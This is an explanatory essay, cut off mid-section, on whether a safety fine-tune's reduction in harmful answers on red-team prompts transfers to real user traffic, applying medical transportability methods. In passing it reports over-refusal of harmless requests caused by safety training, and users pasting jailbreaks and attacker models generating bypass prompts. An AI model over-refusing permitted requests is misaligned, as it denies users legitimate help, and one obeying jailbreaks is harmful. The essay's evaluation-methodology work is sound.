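# Does a safety intervention's measured effect carry over from test prompts to real users? Relative and absolute reductions in harm

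## Test prompts, user traffic and the ways to state a reduction in harm

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on text to answer what a user types. Some of their answers are harmful, such as instructions for a crime, abuse of a minority, or encouragement to someone thinking of suicide. Developers try to make such answers rarer with a safety fine-tune, which is further training aimed at harmful answers. To see whether it worked, they give the old and new models a set of test prompts, most of them written or selected to provoke harm. Many come from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults. The result measures the reduction in harm on the test prompts, but the developer would rather know the reduction among real users, most of whom want help with an essay or a spreadsheet and never raise a dangerous subject.

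Suppose a fine-tune cuts harmful answers on a red-team set from 30% to 6%, and the old model gives the same developer's users 40 harmful answers per 100,000. Using the red-team result to estimate the new model's rate among those users is what medical statisticians call transporting an effect from one population to another. Doctors do the same when they apply a trial's result to patients unlike those who took part.

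### What the rates count

The unit in both figures is one assistant turn, a single answer by the model. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, treats a turn as the user's request, with all the earlier conversation attached, plus the chatbot's response. Conversations in that collection average about 2.5 turns, so 40 harmful answers per 100,000 turns would mean that roughly 100 in 100,000 conversations contained one, if none contained more than one. A rate per user would be higher still.

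A fixed grading procedure labels each answer as harmful or not, and the grader can be a person or another model. An answer labelled harmful is a harmful completion. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of GPT-5 as the grader and had it label only the last answer in each conversation. The procedure has to be the same for test answers and user conversations, because if a stricter grader read the user conversations, part of any gap between the two rates would come from the graders.

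The two populations are the test prompts and user traffic, which is the conversations that real users have with the deployed model. Each has its own baseline rate, the share of answers that are harmful before the intervention. In the example, the baseline is 30% for test prompts and 0.04% for user traffic, so the first is 750 times as high as the second.

### Two answers to every prompt

An effect is a comparison between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. Statisticians describe these two possibilities as potential outcomes, using a framework that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin popularized in the 1970s. For a patient, one potential outcome is whether a stroke follows if they take the drug, and the other is whether it follows if they don't. Nobody can observe both for the same patient. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet,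 Josse and colleagues, 2024) explains that a randomized trial compares averages instead. It assigns the drug to some patients at random and uses the two groups' averages to estimate the average outcomes with and without the drug.

A developer can observe both potential outcomes for a prompt, the old model's answer and the new model's answer. In a study on its Alignment Blog, OpenAI had five of its models each write a new final turn for the same roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations. The earlier turns stayed the same, which limits the comparison because a user who had received a different second answer might have typed a different third message.

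Developers can also run each model on the same prompt many times. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so each prompt has a probability of producing harm under a given model rather than one fixed outcome. One prompt might draw a harmful answer from the old model in seven runs out of ten and from the new model in one. Repeated runs also show whether an overall rate of 30% means that three prompts in ten always produce harm or that every prompt does so three times in ten. Researchers in a medical trial can't make this distinction, because they can't rerun the same five years of a patient's life.

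So the effect on the test prompts can be known about as well as any causal effect, apart from errors in grading. But we are still uncertain how much we can infer from it about the effect on prompts that users send.

### Four measures of one reduction

The harmful rate is *p*₀ before the fine-tune and *p*₁ after it. Colnet and colleagues review the common ways to turn two such rates into one number, and four of them matter here.

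The risk ratio divides the rate of harmful answers after the intervention by the rate before it. On the red-team prompts it is 6%/30%, or 0.2, which is an 80% reduction. The risk difference subtracts the rate before from the rate after, giving minus 24 percentage points. The odds ratio divides the odds after by the odds before, where odds are the number of harmful answers per harmless one. The odds fall from 30/70, about 0.43, to 6/94, about 0.064, so the odds ratio is about 0.15. The survival ratio, named for trials where the bad outcome is death, divides the rate of harmless answers after the intervention by the rate before it, giving 94%/70%, or about 1.34.

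Each measure also yields a forecast for user traffic, if one assumes that the measure keeps the value it had on the test prompts:

| Measure | Formula | Value on the red-team prompts | Implied result in user traffic (baseline 40 per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | *p*₁ / *p*₀ | 0.2 | 8 harmful answers per 100,000 |
| Risk difference | *p*₁ − *p*₀ | −24 points | −23,960 per 100,000: impossible |
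| Odds ratio | [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] | about 0.15 | about 6 harmful answers per 100,000 |
| Survival ratio | (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀) | about 1.34 | 134% of answers harmless: impossible |

The risk difference of 24 percentage points cannot carry over from the test prompts to this traffic. The rate here is 0.04%, so no fine-tune could lower it by more than 0.04 points.

The same thing happens in medicine with far less extreme numbers. Colnet and colleagues use data on drugs for high blood pressure, with stroke within five years as the outcome. The baseline risk of stroke was 20% for patients at moderate risk and 1.5% for those at mild risk. The risk ratio was 0.6 in both groups, but the absolute reduction was 8 percentage points in the first and 0.6 points in the second. Subtracting 8 points from the mild group's 1.5% again gives a risk below zero. The odds ratio differed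 only slightly between the groups, at 0.55 and 0.60.

The researchers in that example had data from both groups, so they could observe that the ratio was constant. The developer in the running example has the effect in one population and only the baseline in the other, so the example doesn't justify assuming a constant ratio there. A plausible-looking result is also weak evidence for the ratio. Multiplying any rate by 0.2 gives a result between zero and the original rate, so a risk ratio below 1 always produces a possible figure, even when the ratio is wrong.

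The odds ratio passes the same weak test but gives a different answer. It equals the risk ratio divided by the survival ratio. On the red-team prompts, that is 0.2 divided by 1.34, or about 0.15. In user traffic, nearly every answer is harmless under either model, so the survival ratio is almost exactly 1 and the odds ratio and risk ratio are nearly equal. They therefore cannot both keep their test values. Among users, either the relative reduction differs from 80% or the odds ratio differs from 0.15, and quite possibly both do. Assuming that the risk ratio carries over leaves a third more harmful answers than assuming that the odds ratio does (8 versus 6).

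It also matters which outcome one counts. Counting harmless answers instead of harmful ones simply inverts the odds ratio, from 0.15 to about 6.7. But it replaces the risk ratio with the survival ratio, which can't be calculated from the risk ratio alone. "80% fewer harmful answers" and "34% more harmless answers" describe the same test result, though the second sounds much less impressive.

The choice between relative and absolute figures affects readers in a similar way. Colnet and colleagues cite two 1992 studies in which physicians' willingness to treat depended on the scale used to report the benefit. In the example, the fine-tune prevents about one harmful answer for every four red-team prompts. If the ratio holds among users, it prevents one for every 3,125 turns. Both figures may be true of the same model, but a developer who publishes only the first tells users very little about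 what will change for them.

### Why the baselines lie so far apart

Red-team sets have high baselines because a low baseline would yield too few harmful answers to compare two models. With a baseline of 30%, a thousand prompts yield about 300 harmful answers from the old model and 60 from the new one. A thousand turns drawn at random from user traffic would contain, on average, fewer than one harmful answer.

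Developers therefore choose prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the usual mix across the industry as synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts, and real user prompts picked for being hard, severe or adversarial. The sets have to get harder as models improve. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model, that it built a more challenging set because recent models had scored so close to perfect on the older standard one that it could no longer detect small improvements.

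OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one group of tests built around cases in which the company's existing models were not yet responding well. For another group, OpenAI had attacker models generate prompts designed to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. The card warns that error rates on the first group are "not representative of average production traffic". A 30% baseline on a set like this reflects both the old model's weaknesses and how hard somebody looked for them.

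User traffic has no such filter, and its rates are lower by orders of magnitude. Williams and colleagues report hateful content in 15.9% of GPT-5.1's answers on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that had earlier led a model to misbehave. In production, they report a rate of 38 per 100,000 turns, close to the running example's baseline of 40.

Studies of "user traffic" cover only part of it. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly, but only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside software that calls the models, and any conversation with an attached file. The rate of harm in the excluded traffic could be higher or lower, and it can't be estimated from their sample.

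WildChat shows how much a baseline can depend on the slice of traffic measured. Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's turns as toxic, and the two agreed on 2.5%. Even the lower figure is about 60 times the baseline in the running example. Part of the gap must come from the measure, since toxicity is not the same as a breach of OpenAI's content rules, and part from the older models. The users probably differed too, since one classifier labelled nearly nine in ten of the toxic user turns it found as sexual, perhaps because the service was free and anonymous. A baseline from a public log therefore can't simply replace one from a company's own traffic.

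WildChat also contains prompts that resemble those in a red-team set. Zhao and colleagues found users pasting in jailbreaks copied from the internet, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. They counted just under 10,000 uses of the seven most prominent jailbreaks. Depending on the jailbreak, a classifier flagged the model's answers to between 16% and 71% of the attempts.

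This suggests one way a traffic baseline of 40 harmful answers per 100,000 turns could arise. Suppose that one user turn in 750 is as provocative as the red-team prompts, and that the old model answers all the others harmlessly. Its 30% failure rate on those provocative turns then produces 40 harmful answers per 100,000 turns. If the fine-tune cuts that rate to 6%, as it did in testing, and causes no harmful answers elsewhere, 8 remain and the risk ratio is the same as in testing.

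But the 40 might instead come from long, ordinary-looking conversations that no red-teamer thought to write, such as one in which the model gradually begins to echo a distressed user's darker thoughts. The fine-tune might have no effect on these, and the rate would then stay at 40. If half the harm came from each source, the rate would fall to 24, a reduction of 40% instead of 80%. The red-team result, a drop from 30% to 6%, would be the same in all these cases.

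## What must stay the same for an effect to carry over

A drop in harmful answers from 30% to 6% on red-team prompts is consistent with 8, 24 or 40 harmful answers per 100,000 turns among users. To pick one of these figures, a developer has to assume that some feature of the fine-tune's effect is the same in both populations. Medical statisticians have proposed several features that might stay the same.

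The assumptions apply within strata, which here are groups of conversations that share measured features such as harm category or number of turns. If a fine-tune works well in short conversations and badly in long ones, its overall effect will usually differ between two populations with different mixes of short and long conversations, but its effect within short conversations may still be the same in both populations.

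### Three assumptions

On test prompts in stratum *x*, the old model's harmful rate is *p*₀(*x*) and the new model's is *p*₁(*x*). In user traffic, the corresponding rates are *q*₀(*x*) and *q*₁(*x*). Before launch, a developer can measure all of these except *q*₁(*x*).

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | *p*₀(*x*) = *q*₀(*x*) and *p*₁(*x*) = *q*₁(*x*) | Each model is harmful equally often in both populations |
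| Equal risk differences | *p*₁(*x*) − *p*₀(*x*) = *q*₁(*x*) − *q*₀(*x*) | The fine-tune removes the same number of percentage points |
| Equal risk ratios | *p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*) = *q*₁(*x*) / *q*₀(*x*) | The fine-tune removes the same fraction of the harm |

Whichever assumption the developer chooses has to hold in every stratum that occurs in user traffic. The ratio also needs baselines above zero.

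Equal outcomes is the strongest of these assumptions. If each model's rate is the same in both populations, then so is every measure calculated from those rates, including the odds ratio and the survival ratio. Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* that a measure can be the same in both populations even when the rates differ. For example, the risk ratio can be 0.2 in two populations whose baseline rates are 30% and 0.04%.

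### Why the ratio and the difference rarely both carry over

*Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) gives a short proof that equal ratios and equal differences can almost never both hold across populations.

Suppose both assumptions hold in some stratum, and call the shared risk ratio *r*. Then *p*₁ = *r* *p*₀ and *q*₁ = *r* *q*₀. The risk difference is (*r* − 1)*p*₀ on the test prompts and (*r* − 1)*q*₀ in user traffic. Setting the two equal gives

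(*r* − 1)(*p*₀ − *q*₀) = 0

The product is zero only if *r* = 1, meaning the fine-tune has no effect in that stratum, or *p*₀ = *q*₀, meaning the old model is equally harmful in both populations. In the second case, applying the same *r* to equal baselines gives equal rates for the new model too, so this case reduces to equal outcomes.

Suppose the fine-tune cuts harm in one stratum from 30% to 6% on the test prompts, and the old model's rate among users is 28%. The new model's rate among users would be 5.6% if the ratio is the same as on the test prompts, and 4% if the difference is the same. With a user baseline of 20%, the two predictions would be 4% and an impossible minus 4%. In the running example, the predictions from the risk ratio and the odds ratio also conflict unless the fine-tune does nothing or the baselines match.

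A developer can check both exceptions before launch. The test shows whether the fine-tune has an effect, and the old model's rates show whether the baselines match. If the fine-tune works and the baselines are far apart, at least one of the two assumptions is false, but the data don't show which. Epidemiologists tend to trust the ratio more, according to Dahabreh and colleagues, who see no logical reason why it should hold in general and recommend using knowledge of the subject to judge each case.

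### From a test ratio to a rate among users

Suppose the developer settles on equal ratios. The new model's harmful rate among users is an average over strata, each weighted by its share of user turns, *w*(*x*):

*q*₁ = Σ *w*(*x*) · *q*₁(*x*)

The developer doesn't know *q*₁(*x*), but it equals the users' baseline *q*₀(*x*) times the users' risk ratio. Equal ratios allow the developer to put the test ratio in place of the unknown one:

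*q*₁ = Σ *w*(*x*) · [*p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)] · *q*₀(*x*)

*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) compares this formula with four other ways to carry over an effect. Dividing the formula's result by the users' overall baseline gives the overall risk ratio among users.

In the running example, the red-team set's 1,000 prompts fall into two strata, 500 short conversations and 500 long ones. The old model gives 250 harmful answers to the short ones and 50 to the long ones, which is 30% overall. The new model gives 25 harmful answers to the short ones and 35 to the long ones, which is 6% overall.

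| Stratum | Test rate, old → new | Test risk ratio | User turns per 100,000 | Harmful answers to users, old model | Predicted, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 50% → 5% | 0.1 | 80,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Long conversations | 10% → 7% | 0.7 | 20,000 | 30 | 21 |
| All | 30% → 6% | 0.2 | 100,000 | 40 | 22 |

The forecast is 22 harmful answers per 100,000 turns, a 45% reduction. Applying the overall test ratio of 0.2 to the overall baseline would have given 8.

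The gap arises because an overall risk ratio is an average of the strata's ratios, weighted by each stratum's share of the old model's harm. Short conversations produced 83% of that harm in the test but only 25% of it among users, so the test result mostly reflects the stratum where the fine-tune works best. The overall ratio among users is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.7, or 0.55. An easy mistake is to weight the two ratios by share of turns (80% and 20%), which gives 0.22.

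### Carrying over outcomes or carrying over effects

The formula takes the effect from the test and the baseline from the users. Colnet and colleagues contrast this with carrying over outcomes, which means taking both models' rates in each stratum from the test and reweighting them to match the users' mix of strata. This second strategy needs no outcome data from the users, and it works for any measure of effect because it yields both rates.

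In the example, applying the old model's test rates of 50% and 10% to the users' mix of conversation lengths predicts 42,000 harmful answers per 100,000 turns, but the true number is 40. Red-team prompts must therefore differ from users' prompts in more than conversation length.

Medical researchers have better measurements to adjust for, but their predictions can still be far off. In *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an American trial that randomly assigned more than 50,000 current and former heavy smokers to screening with CT scans or chest X-rays. Their target population was the part of a national health survey that met the trial's entry criteria. They adjusted for age, smoking history, five illnesses and several other features. When they carried over outcomes from the trial, they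 predicted that 8.7% of people without CT screening would die within six years, but the survey's figure was 15.0%.

Carrying over outcomes and carrying over ratios both gave a risk ratio of 0.92. But the absolute reduction in deaths was 0.62 percentage points with the first method and 1.23 with the second, because the second started from the survey population's own death rate. The second method matches that death rate by construction, so the match doesn't show that the ratio held. Nobody in the survey population had CT screening, so the predicted benefit remains unchecked.

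The two strategies also require measuring different features. To carry over outcomes, a researcher has to measure every feature that predicts the outcome and is distributed differently in the two populations, while carrying over an effect requires measuring only the effect modifiers among them. These are the features that the size of the effect varies with, on the chosen measure. Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of a trial that finds homeopathy does nothing to prevent heart disease. A researcher who carries over outcomes can't draw any conclusion about another country, since unmeasured causes of heart disease may be more common there, but one who carries over effects can argue that homeopathy will do nothing there either.

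Carrying over an effect can require fewer features than carrying over outcomes, but how many fewer depends on the measure. In one simulation by Colnet and colleagues, six features affected the outcome, and four of them had different distributions in the two populations. Carrying over outcomes required all four, as did carrying over every effect measure except the risk difference, which required only two. The simulation generated the outcome by adding an effect to a baseline, so anything that changed the baseline also changed the ratio. Harm rates can't follow that pattern very far, because a fine-tune can't remove more percentage points than the baseline contains. Colnet and colleagues accept that the risk difference loses its advantage when the effect depends on the baseline in this way. If few features change the ratio, then the ratio is the measure that requires fewer features, provided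 the developer knows the users' baseline in each stratum.

The odds ratio is awkward under either view. Colnet and colleagues describe an invented trial in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 among both women and men, but 0.26 for everyone together. No weighted average of the two subgroups can produce that. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible, while the risk ratio and the risk difference are collapsible. Boughdiri and colleagues avoid this problem when the target's baseline is known. They combine the odds ratio with the baseline to get the new rate in each stratum, then average the rates instead of the odds ratios. In the two-stratum example, this gives about 21 harmful answers per 100,000 turns, close to the 22 from the risk ratio.

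But their method still makes the strong assumption that the odds ratio within each stratum is the same in both populations. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) explains that grouping people by every effect modifier is enough for the risk ratio to carry over, but not for the odds ratio. Each stratum still mixes cases with different baseline risks, and the stratum's odds ratio depends on that mix even when the fine-tune has the same odds ratio on every case.

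### Consistency, comparison and overlap

The formula needs a few conditions besides equal ratios. One is consistency, which means that the outcome recorded under a treatment is the outcome that treatment would produce. This condition fails if "the new model" refers to one version in the test and another at launch.

The test must also compare the two models on the same kinds of prompts, and running both models on every prompt ensures this. For the same reason, a randomized trial must give every kind of patient some chance of receiving either treatment.

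Overlap is harder to satisfy. Every stratum in user traffic must also occur in the test, or there is no ratio to apply to it. If no red-teamer wrote a conversation in Swahili or one with sixty turns, the test doesn't measure the effect for those users. A test stratum that never occurs in traffic is harmless, because it gets a weight of zero. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, recommends assessing overlap before estimating anything. Where overlap fails, Colnet and colleagues suggest restricting the target to the kinds of cases the study covered. The developer then has a forecast for only part of the traffic and should say which part.

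The ban on zero baselines, which Dahabreh and colleagues treat as a mild technical requirement, matters more for harmful answers. If the old model never fails on the test prompts in some stratum, the risk ratio there is undefined. If the old model never gives users a harmful answer in some stratum, the formula predicts that the new model won't either, because any ratio times zero is zero. The method therefore misses any new kind of harm that a fine-tune causes in previously safe conversations.

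### Which model the users have now

The formula also requires the users' baseline under the old model, and how hard that is to get depends on which users are using which model. *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two settings.

In the simpler case, everyone in the target population receives the trial's control treatment. A developer is in this position before launch if all users talk to the old model. The baseline is then the rate in the logs. The developer weights each harmful answer that the old model gave to users by the test ratio for its stratum, then adds up the weights. In the example, ten answers count as 0.1 each and thirty as 0.7 each. Once the grader has found the harmful answers, the developer has to sort only those 40 into strata, not all 100,000 turns.

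In the other setting, people in the target population receive different treatments. The equivalent for a developer is offering several models and letting users choose among them. The harm rate in the old model's logs then comes only from people who chose it, and they may differ from everyone else, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose that subscribers and free users each account for half of all turns in long conversations. The old model's harmful rate is 0.05% with subscribers and 0.25% with free users, so it would be 0.15% if everyone used that model. But most subscribers have moved to a newer model, so free users now account for 80% of the old model's turns. The harmful rate in its logs is therefore 0.21%, which is 40% higher than it would be if everyone used it.

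To correct for this, the developer can estimate the old model's rate separately for subscribers and free users, then average the two using each group's share of all traffic. This works if some people in each group still use the old model, and if they are as likely to receive a harmful answer from it as the rest of their group would be. Dahabreh and colleagues allow for features, such as subscription status, that matter for the baseline but not for the ratio. The developer needs to know these features for users but not for the test prompts.

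Researchers can't confirm from logs that the adjustment is complete. Some people may stay with an old model because it refuses less, and researchers can't infer that reason from subscription status. Randomly assigning a small share of traffic to the old model would resolve the uncertainty, if the developer is willing.

### An estimator with two chances to be right

With two strata, counting is enough. With dozens of features, most combinations contain few prompts or none, and the developer has to fit statistical models that predict harmful rates from the features. Those models can be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a doubly robust estimator, which gives the right answer in large samples if either of two sets of fitted models is right. When all users have the old model, it works as follows:

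1. Fit a model that predicts the new model's harmful rate on test prompts, and another for the old model. Fit a third for the old model's rate among users, and a fourth for how much more common each kind of conversation is in user traffic than in the test.
2. Make a first estimate by multiplying each user turn's outcome (1 if harmful, 0 if not) by the predicted risk ratio for that kind of conversation, then averaging.
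3. Return to the test prompts and look for errors in the predictions. Where the new model did more harm than the fitted rate implies, the predicted ratio was too low and the estimate should rise. Where the old model did more harm than its fitted rate implies, the ratio was too high and the estimate should fall.
4. Rescale these errors to user traffic, using the relative frequency of each kind of conversation and the gap between the old model's rates in the two populations. Add the result to the first estimate.

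If the predicted ratios are right, the errors in step 3 cancel on average, even if the rescaling is wrong. The correction in step 4 removes mistakes in the predicted ratios as long as everything used for rescaling is right. Wang and colleagues also advise fitting the models on one half of the data and computing the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves, so that no model is applied to the data it was fitted on.

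Better models and more data don't correct a false assumption about what carries over. Wang and colleagues simulated trials of 250 to 1,000 people and a target sample of 5,000. They gave the two populations equal risk ratios but different baselines, which was bound to favour their estimator because it carries over the ratio. Its bias shrank towards zero as the trials grew, as long as one of its two sets of models was right. They compared it with another doubly robust estimator, which carries over outcomes instead. That one stayed biased even when every fitted model was correct.

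The method was also tried on two real trials of paliperidone, a drug for schizophrenia, with one trial treated as the target. The outcome was a score above 90 on a standard symptom scale after six weeks, which counts as moderately ill. The transported estimate of the risk ratio was 0.46, compared with 0.49 from the target trial's own data. The agreement is encouraging, but the target trial had only 284 patients, and both trials tested the same drug against a placebo for the same six weeks.

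### What changes when the whole input is known

A language model's answer depends on the model, its settings and its input, which includes the developer's instructions, all the earlier turns and any attached files. If all of these are fixed, the probability of a harmful answer is the same whether a red-teamer or an ordinary user sent the input. This differs from medicine, where patients' outcomes depend on genes, habits and luck that nobody recorded. We write the probability of a harmful answer to the complete input *z* as *h*₀(*z*) for the old model and *h*₁(*z*) for the new one.

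If every stratum consisted of a single complete input, equal outcomes would hold automatically, and the risk ratio, risk difference and odds ratio would all carry over. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider equal outcomes implausible in most medical studies, because researchers would have to measure every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. A developer, unlike a medical researcher, has a record of those causes.

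Strata this fine are nearly useless for forecasting because users hardly ever send an input that matches a test prompt word for word. The developer therefore has to group inputs, and the harmful rate in a group is the average of *h*(*z*) over the inputs in it. Red-teamers and users send different long conversations, so the old model's harmful rate in the "long conversations" group can be 10% for one population and 0.15% for the other.

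If *h*₁(*z*)/*h*₀(*z*) is the same for every input in a group, the risk ratio carries over however the mix of those inputs changes, and the same is true of the risk difference if *h*₁(*z*) − *h*₀(*z*) is constant. A developer choosing a measure is guessing which comparison varies least within a group, and which one varies least depends on how the fine-tune works.

The guess can matter a lot. Suppose half of the long test conversations are role-play that slowly escalates, where the fine-tune cuts harm from 8% to 2%. In the other half, the model gradually adopts a distressed user's view of the world, and harm stays at 12%. The two halves average out to the drop from 10% to 7% in the table. If all 30 harmful answers in users' long conversations come from role-play, the fine-tune will cut them to 7.5, and the total for all traffic will be 8.5 per 100,000 turns instead of the predicted 22. If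 they all come from conversations with distressed users, the total will be 31.

Splitting the long conversations by type would fix this, but only if someone thought to do it. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that adjusting for more features generally brings the two populations' baselines closer together, and when the baselines in a stratum are equal, a ratio and a difference from the test give the same forecast. The remaining gap between the old model's rates in the test and among users is therefore a rough guide to how much the forecast depends on the choice of measure. In the example, the test baseline is 4,000 times the users' baseline for short conversations and 67 times for long ones, so the forecast depends almost entirely on that choice.

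Even with complete inputs, the argument holds only if the model stays the same. A filter added at launch changes the probability of harm for the same input, and new developer instructions make every conversation an input that the test never included.

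## Which mechanisms keep a ratio, a difference or an odds ratio constant

Which measure carries over best depends on what the fine-tune does to the model. Medical statisticians have argued about the same question for drugs since the 1950s, and some have worked out what a drug would have to do in the body for each measure to stay constant.

### Count the living or the dead

In 1958 the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps published "Shall we count the living or the dead?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Her rule was to use the risk ratio, which compares the proportions who die, when a treatment lowers the risk of death, and the survival ratio, which compares the proportions who live, when it raises that risk.

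In a passage that Colnet and colleagues quote, Sheps asked for a denominator of persons "who could have been affected by the factor in question". A polio vaccine, for example, can only help children who would otherwise have caught polio. As Huitfeldt explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* (2023), if the vaccine never gives anyone polio, the percentage drop in cases equals the share of those children whom it protects. The percentage rise in children without polio means much less, since most of them were never going to catch it. Smoking, by contrast, can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, so the share of them it kills equals the percentage drop in survivors.

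### Russian roulette

Huitfeldt illustrated the rule with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) uses a version in which Los Angeles picks residents at random and makes them play. During the trial, 17.5% of the players die, compared with 1% of everyone else. In New York, where nobody plays, the death rate is 5%. The mayor there wants to know what the rate would be if everyone played.

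| Measure assumed constant | Value in Los Angeles | Forecast for New York |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 17.5 | 87.5% die |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 52.5% die |
| Risk difference | +16.5 points | 21.5% die |
| Survival ratio | 0.833 | 20.8% die |

The last forecast is correct. A revolver with six chambers and one bullet kills one in six of the 95% who would otherwise have lived, which adds 15.8 points to the existing 5%. The survival ratio of 5/6 is the share of empty chambers. The risk difference gives a close forecast here because few people in either city would have died anyway. In a hospice where 90% of patients die during the same period, adding the risk difference would give a death rate of 106.5%, but the true rate would be 91.7%.

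Colnet and colleagues generalize this by describing any effect on a yes-or-no outcome with two shares. Call them *f*, the share of would-be bad outcomes that the treatment fixes, and *b*, the share of would-be good outcomes that it breaks. The risk after treatment is then

*p*₁ = (1 − *f*) · *p*₀ + *b* · (1 − *p*₀)

The first term is the harm that remains and the second is the harm that the treatment adds. If the treatment only prevents harm, *b* is zero and dividing by *p*₀ gives

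*p*₁ / *p*₀ = 1 − *f*

If it only causes harm, *f* is zero, and subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − *p*₁ = (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*₀), so that

(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀) = 1 − *b*

Neither result depends on the baseline. A purely preventive treatment therefore has the same risk ratio in any two populations where it fixes the same share (*f*) of would-be bad outcomes, and a purely harmful one has the same survival ratio wherever it breaks the same share (*b*) of would-be good ones. In Russian roulette, *f* is 0 and *b* is 1/6.

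### Why the shares might be equal

A revolver's equal shares come from its number of chambers. For patients, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2022) suppose in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that an unrecorded feature, which they call a switch, determines whether a treatment works. Penicillin, for example, prevents rheumatic fever after a throat infection if the patient has a susceptible strain of the bacteria. If the strain is unrelated to a patient's other risks, susceptible strains are equally common among patients who would develop rheumatic fever without penicillin and those who wouldn't, and *f* is the share of patients who carry one. Two hospitals with the same mix of strains will then see the same risk ratio, even if one treats much sicker people.

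Penicillin can also cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Here the switch might be a gene. If carriers are no more likely than others to have anaphylaxis from other causes, *b* is the share of carriers and the survival ratio is stable.

The rule depends on three conditions: the treatment works in only one direction, the switch is independent of the causes of the baseline risk, and the switch is equally common in both populations, at least within strata. Huitfeldt and colleagues call these strong assumptions and describe their argument as purely theoretical.

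The independence condition can greatly change a forecast. An Israeli study linked Pfizer's Covid vaccine to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, with a risk ratio of 3.2. For a patient whose baseline risk is 1%, a constant risk ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while a constant survival ratio, 0.999973 in the same study, predicts 1.0027%. Martin Modrák explains the gap in *Count the living or the dead?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. His intuition is that the vaccine doesn't worsen whatever already makes someone prone to myocarditis, such as a history of HIV, and harms only people with some rare and separate condition. If the two vulnerabilities tend to occur together, the survival ratio will understate the danger to this patient.

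### What a fine-tune would have to do

Sheps and her successors wrote about patients. The rest of this section extends their arguments to language models, and that reasoning is ours except where we name a source.

Suppose a fine-tune trains the model to check each answer before writing it and to refuse if the answer looks dangerous. The check blocks four in five would-be harmful answers and never makes a harmless answer harmful. Then *f* is 0.8, *b* is 0 and the risk ratio is 0.2 at any baseline rate of harm. The rate falls from 30% to 6% on the red-team prompts and from 40 to 8 per 100,000 among users.

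This depends on the check catching the same share of harm in test prompts and among users. If it misses more of the harm in users' long conversations, *f* will be lower among users and the forecast of 8 will be too optimistic.

Combining all kinds of harm into one measure makes this worse. Huitfeldt and colleagues don't apply their rule for preventive treatments to death from any cause, because no drug prevents every kind of death. Likewise, fine-tuning a model not to give weapons instructions does nothing about encouragement of self-harm. The risk ratio for "any harmful answer" will therefore depend on how much of the harm involves weapons, even if the ratio for weapons alone is stable.

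Safety training commonly makes models refuse some harmless requests, and the survival ratio is the natural candidate for the measure of this side effect that stays constant. Suppose a test set contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. The old model refuses 20% of them and the new one refuses 28%. The share answered falls from 80% to 72%, so the survival ratio is 72/80, or 0.9, and the new model refuses one in ten of the requests that the old one would have answered.

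If the old model refuses 1% of users' harmless requests, a constant survival ratio predicts that the new one will refuse 10.9%, while a constant risk ratio of 1.4 predicts 1.4%. Sheps's rule supports the higher figure only if the switch is equally common in both populations. It almost certainly isn't here, because the new refusals are probably triggered by words like "kill", which appear in all the test prompts but not in most users' requests. If one user request in fifty has such wording and the fine-tune affects no others, refusals will rise to about 1.2%. The test result carries over to users' alarming-sounding requests, so the developer needs to know what share of all user requests these make up.

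The rule depends on the direction of the effect, so analysts who don't know the direction in advance can use the switch relative risk, which Mark van der Laan and colleagues proposed in 2007. It equals the risk ratio if the treatment lowers the risk and the survival ratio if the treatment raises the risk. This would suit a developer who tests dozens of harm categories at once, some of which may get worse.

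However, the forecast is fragile when the baselines are far apart. Suppose a category has a baseline of 2% on test prompts and 40 per 100,000 among users. If the test rate falls to 1.9%, the forecast for users is 38 per 100,000. If it rises to 2.1%, the survival ratio implies that the fine-tune makes about one in a thousand harmless answers harmful, and the forecast is 142 per 100,000. On 1,000 test prompts, the two results differ by only two answers, which could easily be chance.

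### A fault that strikes everywhere: the case for the difference

A switch can also matter only when the drug is absent. Huitfeldt and colleagues imagine bacteria that always cause rheumatic fever unless the patient takes penicillin, however strong the patient's immune system. They consider such switches rare in biology and tentatively suggest an evolutionary reason. Our ancestors never took modern drugs, so a gene that matters only when such a drug is present would not have been under selection, while one that matters only when it is absent would have been under strong selection.

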